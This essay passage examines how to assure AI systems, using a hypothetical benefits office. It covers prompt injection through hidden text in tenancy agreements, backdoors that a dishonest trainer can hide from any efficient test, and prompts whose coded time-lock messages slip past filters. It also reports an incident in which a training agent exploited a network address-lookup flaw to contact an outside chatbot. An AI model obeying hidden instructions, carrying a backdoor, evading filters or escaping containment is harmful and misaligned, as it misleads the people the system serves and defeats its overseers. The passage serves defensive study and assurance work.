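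The office might gain more by giving its models different versions of the same document than by using different models. One model could receive the text extracted from a tenancy agreement, including any hidden text, while another received only an image of the page as a person would see it. If the hidden text caused the first model to report a rent of 950, the second should still report the visible 700, and a few lines of ordinary code could detect the difference and alert a caseworker. This check would not catch a forged figure printed on the page, because both models would read the same figure.

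## What can theory guarantee, and what does it rule out?

Theory can prescribe a design, as it does with DHR. It can also explain why a problem returns after each repair, and it can limit what anyone may claim about a system.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier proofs that adversarial examples arise from the geometry of inputs made of very many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each were drawn independently from a standard bell curve, and a classifier got 1% of such inputs wrong. At least 99% of all inputs would then lie within a distance of 4.65 of one the classifier gets wrong. A typical input would have a length of about 388, so a change of just over 1% of that length could be enough to cause a mistake. Real scans aren't random numbers, so these figures don't apply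 to them directly. Still, this explanation is useful because it shows why the benefits office should expect some adversarial examples to survive every improvement to its classifier, and should check important facts against a second source.

Engineers can also use a theorem to decide what to build. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a majority vote among a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input stays the same if the change to the input is small enough. Engineers can get that protection by building the noise and the vote into the system. CaMeL's rule of planning before reading is a similar design prescription.

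Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. The office therefore shouldn't write in its safety documents that testing showed the rented model to be free of backdoors. It can list the tests it ran, but it also needs evidence about who trained the model and a plan for limiting what a backdoored model could do.

### Randomised smoothing

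Suppose the office uses a classifier to sort scans into pay slips, tenancy agreements and doctors' letters. With randomised smoothing, software makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common label.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winning label can't change as long as the total change to the scan is smaller than

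R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64

The formula works because the noisy copies of an altered scan still overlap heavily with the noisy copies of the original, which limits how much the vote can shift. In the worst case, a change of 0.64, or 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, cuts the winner's share of the vote from 90% to 50%, at which point another label could win. A change of 0.3 would leave the winner with at least 75%.

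Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For 49% of the test images, their classifier gave the correct label and guaranteed that no change smaller than 0.5 would alter it. No other certified defence had previously worked on ImageNet.

The guarantee is slow to compute because the software has to estimate pA from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the office can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.2 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is still only about 1.9, for a hundred times as much computing. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this slowness the method's main weakness. More noise can also increase the radius, but it hides detail that the classifier needs. *An Overview and Prospective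 Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

The radius covers only very slight changes. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker spread a change of 0.64 evenly over a 224-by-224 image, every value would move by less than half of one of the 255 steps of brightness. The method is good at resisting invisible changes like this. Turning 20 white pixels black is a change of about 7.7, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who alters a digit in an image. The guarantee is also only that the label will stay the same, even if the original label was wrong.

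Harmful meaning in text has no comparable radius, because adding the word "not" can reverse a decision, while an attacker can rephrase a request for weapon instructions without keeping a single word of it. Engineers can convert text to numbers and add noise to them, but the guarantee then applies to distances between those numbers, which only loosely match differences in meaning. The landlord's hidden instruction adds whole sentences to a document, which is not a small change by any such measure.

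### Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification can prove properties of a network without adding noise to its inputs. An engineer specifies a condition on the inputs and another on the outputs, for example that every scan within a small distance of a given pay slip scan must also be classified as a pay slip. A verifier then proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

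Many verifiers start with the range of values each input can take. They work through the network layer by layer, calculating the range of values that each neuron, or small computing unit, could produce. The verifier deliberately overestimates these ranges, so if they satisfy the required property, the real values do too. If they don't, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. In a common type of network, each neuron is either on or off, and 30 undecided neurons can have more than a billion combinations. Much of the research is therefore on ways to rule out many cases at once.

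*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. Its test problems included ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. Including a network in the contest doesn't mean that the tools could prove much about it. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned is almost a hundred times the size of VGG-16. At two bytes per parameter, it would not fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on the largest graphics processor available to contestants.

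Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. NNV, one of the competing tools, includes a method that works better on larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. The contest awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. The organisers could check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they generally had no independent way to confirm that none existed.

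Even a much faster verifier would need a precise property to prove. An engineer can easily write "this scan still counts as a pay slip" as a condition on a network's outputs, but not "this letter explains the refusal fairly". For now, the office could verify a small document classifier, but not the language model that writes its letters.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a dishonest outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

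One version of the backdoor works with any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a check that changes the model's decision whenever an application contains a valid signature in its least important digits. The bank doesn't have the key, so it can test as many applications as it likes without finding one that the honest and backdoored models treat differently. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the bank can only query the model. An inspector who could read the model's internals might notice the extra check.

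A stronger version defeats that inspector too, but the proofs cover only two simple kinds of model: an older technique called Random Fourier Features, and networks with a single hidden layer. The company runs the correct training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient method can then tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly, even with full access to the model and its training data. An efficient method here is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

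The proof for Random Fourier Features assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the single-layer networks assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, which is a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

Both versions require a dishonest trainer. Someone who only plants documents on the web has less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. The benefits office therefore needs to worry about this theorem only as much as it distrusts its provider or the provider's employees.

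The result also means that a dishonest trainer could deliver a classifier that looks exactly like a perfectly robust one even though every input has an adversarial example. The guarantee from randomised smoothing still holds, because it applies to the vote the office runs itself, whatever classifier it received.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding noise as one remedy. It works only if the office knows how large a change the backdoor needs, and a trainer who knows about the noise can plan for a larger change. Further training may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it. The trainer could instead prove that it followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers it didn't choose. This would take much more computing than ordinary training, and it wouldn't suit an office that relies on the provider's expertise to choose the procedure.

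### Hiding instructions from a filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that filters have a similar limit. The main theorem covers filters that run much faster than the model, have no access to its internals, and must let nearly all innocent prompts through. The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts vary a great deal. Under these conditions, for some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

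The attacker hides a coded message in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. Wherever several words could naturally come next, the coded message determines which one the attacker uses, so the finished prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the coded message from the words, solves a puzzle to obtain the key, decodes the message and follows it.

The filter fails because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, which is called a time-lock puzzle. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The sequence begins 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and ends at 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Subtracting 1 from each factor and multiplying the results gives 60, the remainder of 2¹⁰ divided by 60 is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With a number hundreds of digits long and a huge number of squarings, an attacker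 who chose the factors can prepare the puzzle quickly, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. The theorem assumes that nobody can find a shortcut without the factors, even with many computers working together.

Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the proof assumes that one-way functions (calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse) exist. In the other, the model has a public key, and the proof assumes that secure public-key encryption exists.

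Ball and colleagues also use time-lock puzzles to prove that filters that check the model's answers can fail, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But in their construction, an answer is harmful only because of a message locked inside it, which is unlike most harms that a real filter has to catch. A filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them can also fail if the hidden message survives the edits.

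### Why deployed systems may still be secure

Both papers prove that bad cases exist, not that every case is bad. Goldwasser and colleagues show what a dishonest trainer could do, not that any provider has done it. Ball and colleagues construct a model that decodes hidden puzzles and obeys them. They acknowledge that its behavior may be contrived, but reply that apparently artificial flaws have often foreshadowed real attacks, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw that had once looked like a curiosity. This precedent is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it isn't evidence about a particular model.

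The theorem matters most to anyone who hopes that a good enough filter will one day be sufficient by itself. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed that today's filters already fail for simpler reasons.

Ball and colleagues also conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe. Their theorems concern filters that try to recognise harm or edit it out while leaving innocent text usable, so the conclusion does not extend to every outside control. The benefits office's much stricter rule, that its quarantined model may return only a number for the rent, limits the damage without having to recognise an attack.

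### The cryptography results of late 2026

Between October and December 2026, AI systems overturned several beliefs about which problems are hard. All the theorems above assume that certain problems are hard, but none of the published results refutes those assumptions.

| Theorem | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors hidden from queries | Secure digital signatures exist | Stands, because several kinds of signature are unaffected |
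| Backdoors in Random Fourier Features | General lattice problems are hard | Stands, because the new quantum attack needs special structure |
| Backdoors in single-layer networks | Planted cliques are hard to find | Stands, because no polynomial-time method has appeared |
| Limits on fast prompt filters and on output filters | Repeated squaring has no shortcut without the factors | No published break, but a large quantum computer would break it |
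| Limits on filters when the model cooperates | One-way functions or public-key encryption exist | Stands |

In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short logical conditions. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm beats the exponential limit but is nowhere near polynomial time, and that it gives nothing new for many other hard problems. The refutation removes one argument for thinking that cliques are hard to find in general, but it does not provide a fast way to find planted ones.

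The refutation did lead to new attacks on lattices. Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive some in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, but they would beat existing methods only at astronomical sizes.

On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that two widely used structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers in theory, though general lattice problems apparently still do. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) adds that the speed-up applies to structures far larger than those in current standards. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers' group CIRG, estimates that the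 attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest standard settings. The group also thinks other Anthropic findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which the backdoor proof uses.

The December 5 announcement is harder to assess. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms. They said NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Computational Complexity's *Cryptography Primer* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the weakness is in elliptic-curve protocols, and describes hash functions as almost certainly safe. Engineers can build digital signatures from hash functions alone, so the signature backdoor doesn't depend on elliptic curves. The time-lock puzzle doesn't depend on them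 either, although a fast way of factoring large numbers would break it. Ball and colleagues mention newer lattice-based puzzles as a possible replacement.

Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote both impossibility papers, also thinks that the foundations of cryptography still hold. She discloses in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but CIRG reached a similar view of unstructured lattices.

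If someone broke one of these assumptions, the theorem that depends on it would no longer be proven, but the office wouldn't necessarily have a working filter or backdoor detector. If one-way functions turned out not to exist, most modern encryption would also fail, which would be a more urgent problem for the office.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe instead of searching it for faults. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a way to do this. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. If certainty isn't possible, the proof may instead establish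 an upper bound on the probability of failure.

For the benefits office, the world model would have to cover the payment rules, what the case records mean and what happens to a household when its benefits stop. The specification might forbid demanding repayment without evidence of an overpayment.

Bloomfield and Rushby called such proposals speculative in June 2025. They argue that avoiding faults in a critical component requires a thorough understanding of how it works, which is currently infeasible for AI. Supporters answer that an AI could write a conventional program or a plan, and the verifier could check that instead of the network. They also expect AI to write many of the proofs, which people could trust because a fairly small program can check each step.

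AI now writes such proofs in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) cites a computer-generated formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs itself within five years. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis also came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the accompanying paper, so anyone relying on a machine-checked proof should check exactly what it establishes.

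These advances make the verifier much more plausible, but they help less with the world model and the specification. An AI might now write a program that calculates awards, together with a proof that the program follows the income rules as the office stated them. The proof wouldn't show that the office had stated the law correctly or that a pay slip was genuine. And if a language model sometimes follows hidden instructions, even a better prover can't prove that it never does.

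Bengio and colleagues also propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals and could judge whether another system's actions were dangerous. Ball and colleagues object that even a very capable judge can miss harmful outputs. They add that if the judge were as capable as the system it watched, there would be little reason to keep the untrusted system. A proof checker avoids the first objection by rejecting everything that arrives without a proof, but the office would then lose any useful work that nobody could prove safe.

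Machine-written proofs may at first be most useful for the conventional software that Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer to trust anyway, such as CaMeL's interpreter or a DHR arbiter that compares three rents. The arbiter has an exact specification, so an AI could plausibly write both the program and its proof.

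## What evidence would justify trusting a system?

The simplest evidence is a record of tests. The benefits office could run its assistant on thousands of past claims, count how many of its letters are wrong and decide whether that number is acceptable. This works for fairly common errors, but ruling out very rare failures would take an impractical number of tests.

### The statistical limit of testing

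Suppose the office runs n tests and finds no failures. Suppose too that the tests are independent of one another and representative of the cases the assistant will handle in service. If the assistant's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the office can be 95% confident that the assistant fails no more than about three times in 1,000. If it sends 1,000 letters a day, about three could be wrong every day.

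Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a million demands as an example of the limits that assurance has to justify. They say safety-critical control systems usually require less than one in a billion.

| Claimed limit on failures | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Time at 1,000 letters a day |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 3 days |
| One in a million | 3 million | About 8 years |
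| One in a billion | 3 billion | About 8,200 years |

The office could save time by running tests in parallel, but it would still need three million realistic cases with known correct answers to support the one-in-a-million claim. A single failure among them would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million.

Engineers of conventional systems support claims of such low failure rates with both tests and a near-complete understanding of the system. Without that understanding of its model, the office would have to base any claim about very rare failures mainly on the ordinary software around the model.

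### Attackers, updates and new uses

The formula treats each test as a random draw from the cases to come, but an attacker doesn't choose documents at random. If one document in ten million contained wording that deceived the model, ordinary testing would probably never include it, but the landlord could search for that wording and use it every time. Error-free results on honest documents therefore put no limit on how often attacks will succeed.

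Testing with known attacks provides only partial evidence, because an adaptive attacker will look for others. No attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios had been a random sample of real attacks, which they weren't, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.7%.

A model update causes a different problem, because three million clean letters would be evidence about the version that wrote them, not necessarily about the updated one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI products built on another company's model, which that company may change without notice. The office can cause the same problem by changing its prompts, its document search or the tools the model can call.

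Tests can also become less relevant when people use the same model in a new way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. The benefits office could have a similar problem if it tested its assistant on single letters and then asked it to spend several weeks trying to get an applicant's missing documents.

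### Building an assurance case

An assurance case combines test results with other reasons for trusting a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Lee and colleagues use the common division of a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result or a log, and an argument explains why that fact supports the claim. A good case also records defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim may be false or an argument may not hold.

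Suppose the office writes a case for the assistant it rebuilt to follow CaMeL's design. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, the American defence proposal, recommends a top claim that covers a system's scope, outcomes, risks and lifecycle. The office's version might be: "While it handles housing claims, the assistant will issue correct decisions without unacceptable risk to applicants' money or privacy, for as long as we use it." It then divides this into three sub-claims:

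| Sub-claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy: hidden text can't put another person's records into a letter | A review of the interpreter's code, and tests in which an attacker controls the quarantined model's answers | Ordinary software enforces the plan, and the plan never fetches anyone else's records |
| Repayment: no repayment demand goes out without a caseworker's informed approval | Tests of the software that holds each demand, and a trial in which caseworkers caught all 20 planted mistakes | The software ensures that someone approves each demand, and the trial suggests that they read it first |
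| Accuracy: no more than one award letter in 1,000 states the wrong amount | A clean run on 3,000 past claims, chosen at random and checked by experienced caseworkers | With no failures in 3,000 tests, the 95% upper bound is one in 1,000 |

A reviewer then doubts the accuracy claim because hidden text in a tenancy agreement could make the model report a false rent. If this trick works, it will produce a wrong award every time. The 3,000 tests used honest past claims, so they don't show how often landlords will try it. The doubt defeats the accuracy claim and also the top claim, which depends on it.

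The test results still support a narrower claim about documents that nobody has tampered with. The office would have to add a claim that it can detect hidden text. It could support this by comparing the extracted text with an image of the page, and by asking testers who know about the comparison to try to get around it. It would also have to record the remaining risk from forged agreements and the name of the manager who accepted it.

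### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Bloomfield and Rushby also developed a stricter form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. It requires a justification for every step of an argument, including steps an ordinary case might leave unstated. The benefits case assumes that privacy, repayment and accuracy cover all the serious risks. Under Assurance 2.0, the office would have to state this assumption as a separate claim and support it, probably with a hazard analysis. A reviewer could then point out that a letter might state the right amount but give the wrong deadline for an appeal, which none of the three sub-claims covers.

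The method also involves judging how strongly each piece of evidence favours a claim over its alternatives. Suppose careful caseworkers catch 98% of mistakes and those who skim catch 70%. If each catch is independent, careful caseworkers have a 67% chance of finding all 20 planted mistakes, while those who skim have a 0.08% chance. The trial result is more than 800 times as likely if the caseworkers are careful, so it is strong evidence. Now suppose the model's provider holds a certificate for good development practice, which 90% of careful providers and 80% of careless ones also hold. The certificate, though genuine, hardly helps the office tell whether its provider is careful.

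Assurance 2.0 sets a demanding standard for finishing an assurance case, called indefeasibility: its developers must be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. They search for defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine the case, and record how they responded to each one, whether by refuting it, changing the system, weakening the claim or openly accepting the risk. Later reviewers can then see which doubts the developers considered. But nobody can list every possible doubt, and in practice the percentages used to weigh evidence are often estimates, so the method still depends on its users' judgement.

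### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage developers of the most capable models to produce and share safety cases, and to support outside reviewers. Much of the work since then has been on adapting the method. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, collected in August 2025, to classify the claims, arguments and evidence that suit AI. They think older safety cases fit AI poorly because engineers design systems such as aircraft controls to a specification, while developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it.

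Lee and colleagues offer reusable patterns for four situations common in AI: developers learn what a system can do by testing it, the system keeps changing, decisions depend on a numerical threshold, or the task has no agreed right answer. In the last situation, developers often argue that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. The benefits office could argue that its assistant explains refusals at least as clearly as caseworkers do, but it would first have to measure how clearly caseworkers explain them, which few offices are likely to have done. It would also have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Lee and colleagues list comparisons without an explicit threshold among the weaknesses to look for in existing cases.

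*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* aims to help the US Department of Defense field AI faster without overlooking serious risks. It divides the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance, with approval gates and a written plan for keeping the assurance case valid. Existing safety and security documents can serve as evidence, so programmes don't have to repeat tests.

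The framework's best argument for a single assurance case is that separate reviews can miss risks that fall between them. Security testers might examine a robot's software for familiar flaws while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Neither would necessarily check whether an altered image could make the robot move dangerously. The framework's definition of an "assured" system is weaker. It requires the relevant stakeholders to have sufficient confidence in the top claim and to have accepted the case for it. The result therefore depends heavily on how critically those people read the case, and a department in a hurry may not encourage careful reading.

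OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases after the break-in at Hugging Face. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most capable models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

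According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require the documentation for a training run to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review it, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for its safety case, and the company considers safety in performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

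In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a broader process. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

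The argument for trusting a model has to change when it moves from research to real work. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Evidence that a sandbox held during training is then of little use, and the argument depends more on the model's alignment and on filters.

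### Do assurance cases find faults?

These proposals assume that writing a case will expose problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. That is plausible, since the benefits office might never have thought about hidden text if a reviewer had not asked what its 3,000 tests covered, but this claim about the method needs evidence too.

In their review, Lee and colleagues asked which kinds of claim, argument and evidence suit AI, and whether researchers could turn them into reusable templates. The review was not designed to provide evidence that would justify trusting a system. The studies it covered averaged 3.37 out of 5 for quality, but a well-written study of a safety case doesn't show that the case caught any problems. Lee and colleagues also applied their own method to a government system that evaluates tenders, which can show that the method is usable but not that it finds more faults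 than the alternatives.

Researchers could test assurance cases directly by giving several teams the same system with the same planted faults. Some teams would write an assurance case, while others would spend the same number of hours on ordinary testing and review. Researchers could then compare how many faults each group found and how many false alarms it raised. Companies could also publish how many times a case led them to change a system or cancel a release. A record of ten cases and ten approvals could mean that a company builds very good systems or that it doesn't read the cases closely.

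### Bias, paperwork and stale arguments

People who write a safety case usually want to reach a particular conclusion, so they may look for evidence that supports it and stop when they have enough. A long document can also give managers confidence even if nobody has checked it. Both problems contributed to the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the key dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe anyway.

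Supporters of safety cases can fairly reply that this one was badly done. But a method that works only when people apply it conscientiously needs a way to ensure that they do. Assurance 2.0 makes searching for doubts part of the work. OpenAI's guidelines go further by requiring someone who didn't write the safety case to look for flaws in the argument and assess the risk separately in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Auditors and internal oversight bodies also get access so they can check the evidence themselves.

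This kind of challenge works only if people can disagree without risking their jobs. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, say in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The letter is one side's account of a dispute, and it doesn't show that anyone weakened a dissent report. Still, reviewers whose careers depend on the company have a reason to be cautious, and that is an argument for including outside assessors as well.

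Even a well-reviewed assurance case can go out of date. The usual remedy is to link its claims to measurements of the running system, so that a bad reading prompts a new review of the argument. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes that AI assurance follow the example of computer security, where many organisations have replaced occasional audits with continuous monitoring. Its software turns the evidence for each control into a pass or a fail and combines the results into a rating for a system or a whole organisation. If a control fails, the office can see which claim is no longer supported.

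Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing frameworks and found that they relied on documents and lacked the automation needed for AI agents. They rated their own framework "posture-ready", the top rating on a benchmark they had designed themselves. They also showed how the framework could link the Australian government's AI guardrails to evidence from Microsoft 365 Copilot. This shows that such links are possible, but it doesn't establish that the ratings would predict a failure.

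A September 2026 incident at OpenAI is better evidence that monitoring can expose a false assumption, in this case that a training environment was isolated. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent in that environment used a flaw in the network's address-lookup settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added more barriers. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

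The guidelines apply the same principle to the safety case itself. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every training run that relies on that case. The benefits office could adopt a smaller version of this rule by holding all letters for a caseworker whenever the provider updates the model, until the office has repeated its tests. It could also reopen its safety case before using the assistant for another benefit.

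Some claims are hard to monitor with a pass or fail. If a log showed that a caseworker had approved every repayment demand, the repayment control would pass each day, even if caseworkers had stopped reading the demands. To check whether the approvals were still informed, the office would have to keep planting mistakes among the real demands, count how many the caseworkers caught, and make sure that no planted mistake reached an applicant.

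## What does European Union law require?

European Union law will require the benefits office to document most of the evidence in its assurance case, but the office will also judge that evidence itself. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats a risky AI system much as older laws treat a lift or a toy. The maker must show that the product meets certain requirements before anyone uses it, and authorities can check it afterwards.

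The maker first determines the system's risk class. The AI Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, imposes transparency duties on others, such as chatbots, and places few obligations on the rest. The strict requirements, called "essential requirements", describe a result, such as resilience to attack, without prescribing how to achieve it. European standards bodies write harmonised standards that explain how to meet these requirements in practice. The maker or an outside body then carries out a conformity assessment to check the system against the requirements. If the system passes, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. Market surveillance authorities can later demand the documents, investigate and order the system off the market.

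A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that existing law already requires an outside assessor to check. It can also be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, refers to eight such areas, including biometrics, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

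### What Article 15 demands

Article 15 of the Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that a high-risk system must meet throughout its lifecycle. The maker must declare the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. Robustness means being as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Makers may achieve it through redundancy, so a design like DHR would be acceptable but not compulsory. Cybersecurity means resisting attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit vulnerabilities to change the system's use, outputs or performance.

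The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". It doesn't list prompt injection, but the general duty almost certainly covers the landlord's hidden text, because the text is an input designed to cause a mistake and the landlord is an outsider exploiting a vulnerability. It is harder to argue that the duty covers a false rent printed openly on a forged agreement, because that exploits no flaw in the system.

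Article 15 uses the word "appropriate" six times but does not specify how much security is enough. Anthropic's stronger attacker succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in about 13% of attempts, even with added safeguards. The article gives no way to decide whether that rate would be appropriate for an assistant that reads strangers' documents, because it sets no acceptable success rate, number of attempts or level of skill for the attacker. It requires makers to publish a figure for accuracy, but not for resistance to attack.

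There is a reasonable case for this vagueness. One threshold could hardly suit both a benefits assistant and a medical scanner, and it would soon be out of date. Claude Opus 5 would have met a legal limit of 5% against one version of Anthropic's attack tool and failed it against the next, so a limit would mean little without a detailed test procedure. Such a procedure would need frequent revision, and laws are slow to change.

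*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not an adversary causes them. The Act, by contrast, puts accidental faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. An engineer who reports a "robustness" score against adversarial examples may therefore be supplying evidence for the Act's cybersecurity requirement rather than its robustness requirement.

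The Act relies on later documents to fill these gaps. Article 15 requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, though it doesn't mention cybersecurity there. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the requirements. These may help makers but won't settle disputes, because, as the Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), its guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

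### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines whether a maker may assess its own system or must use a notified body, an outside organisation that national authorities have approved for the work.

| High-risk system | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the maker has applied only part of them | A notified body |
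| The other seven areas, including public benefits | The maker |
| Products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires |

If standards are late, the Commission can write "common specifications" to take their place. If neither exists, a company selling facial recognition would need an outside assessor, while the benefits office would still assess itself. The office seems to need an outside assessor more than the company does, because it has no experience of testing AI. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

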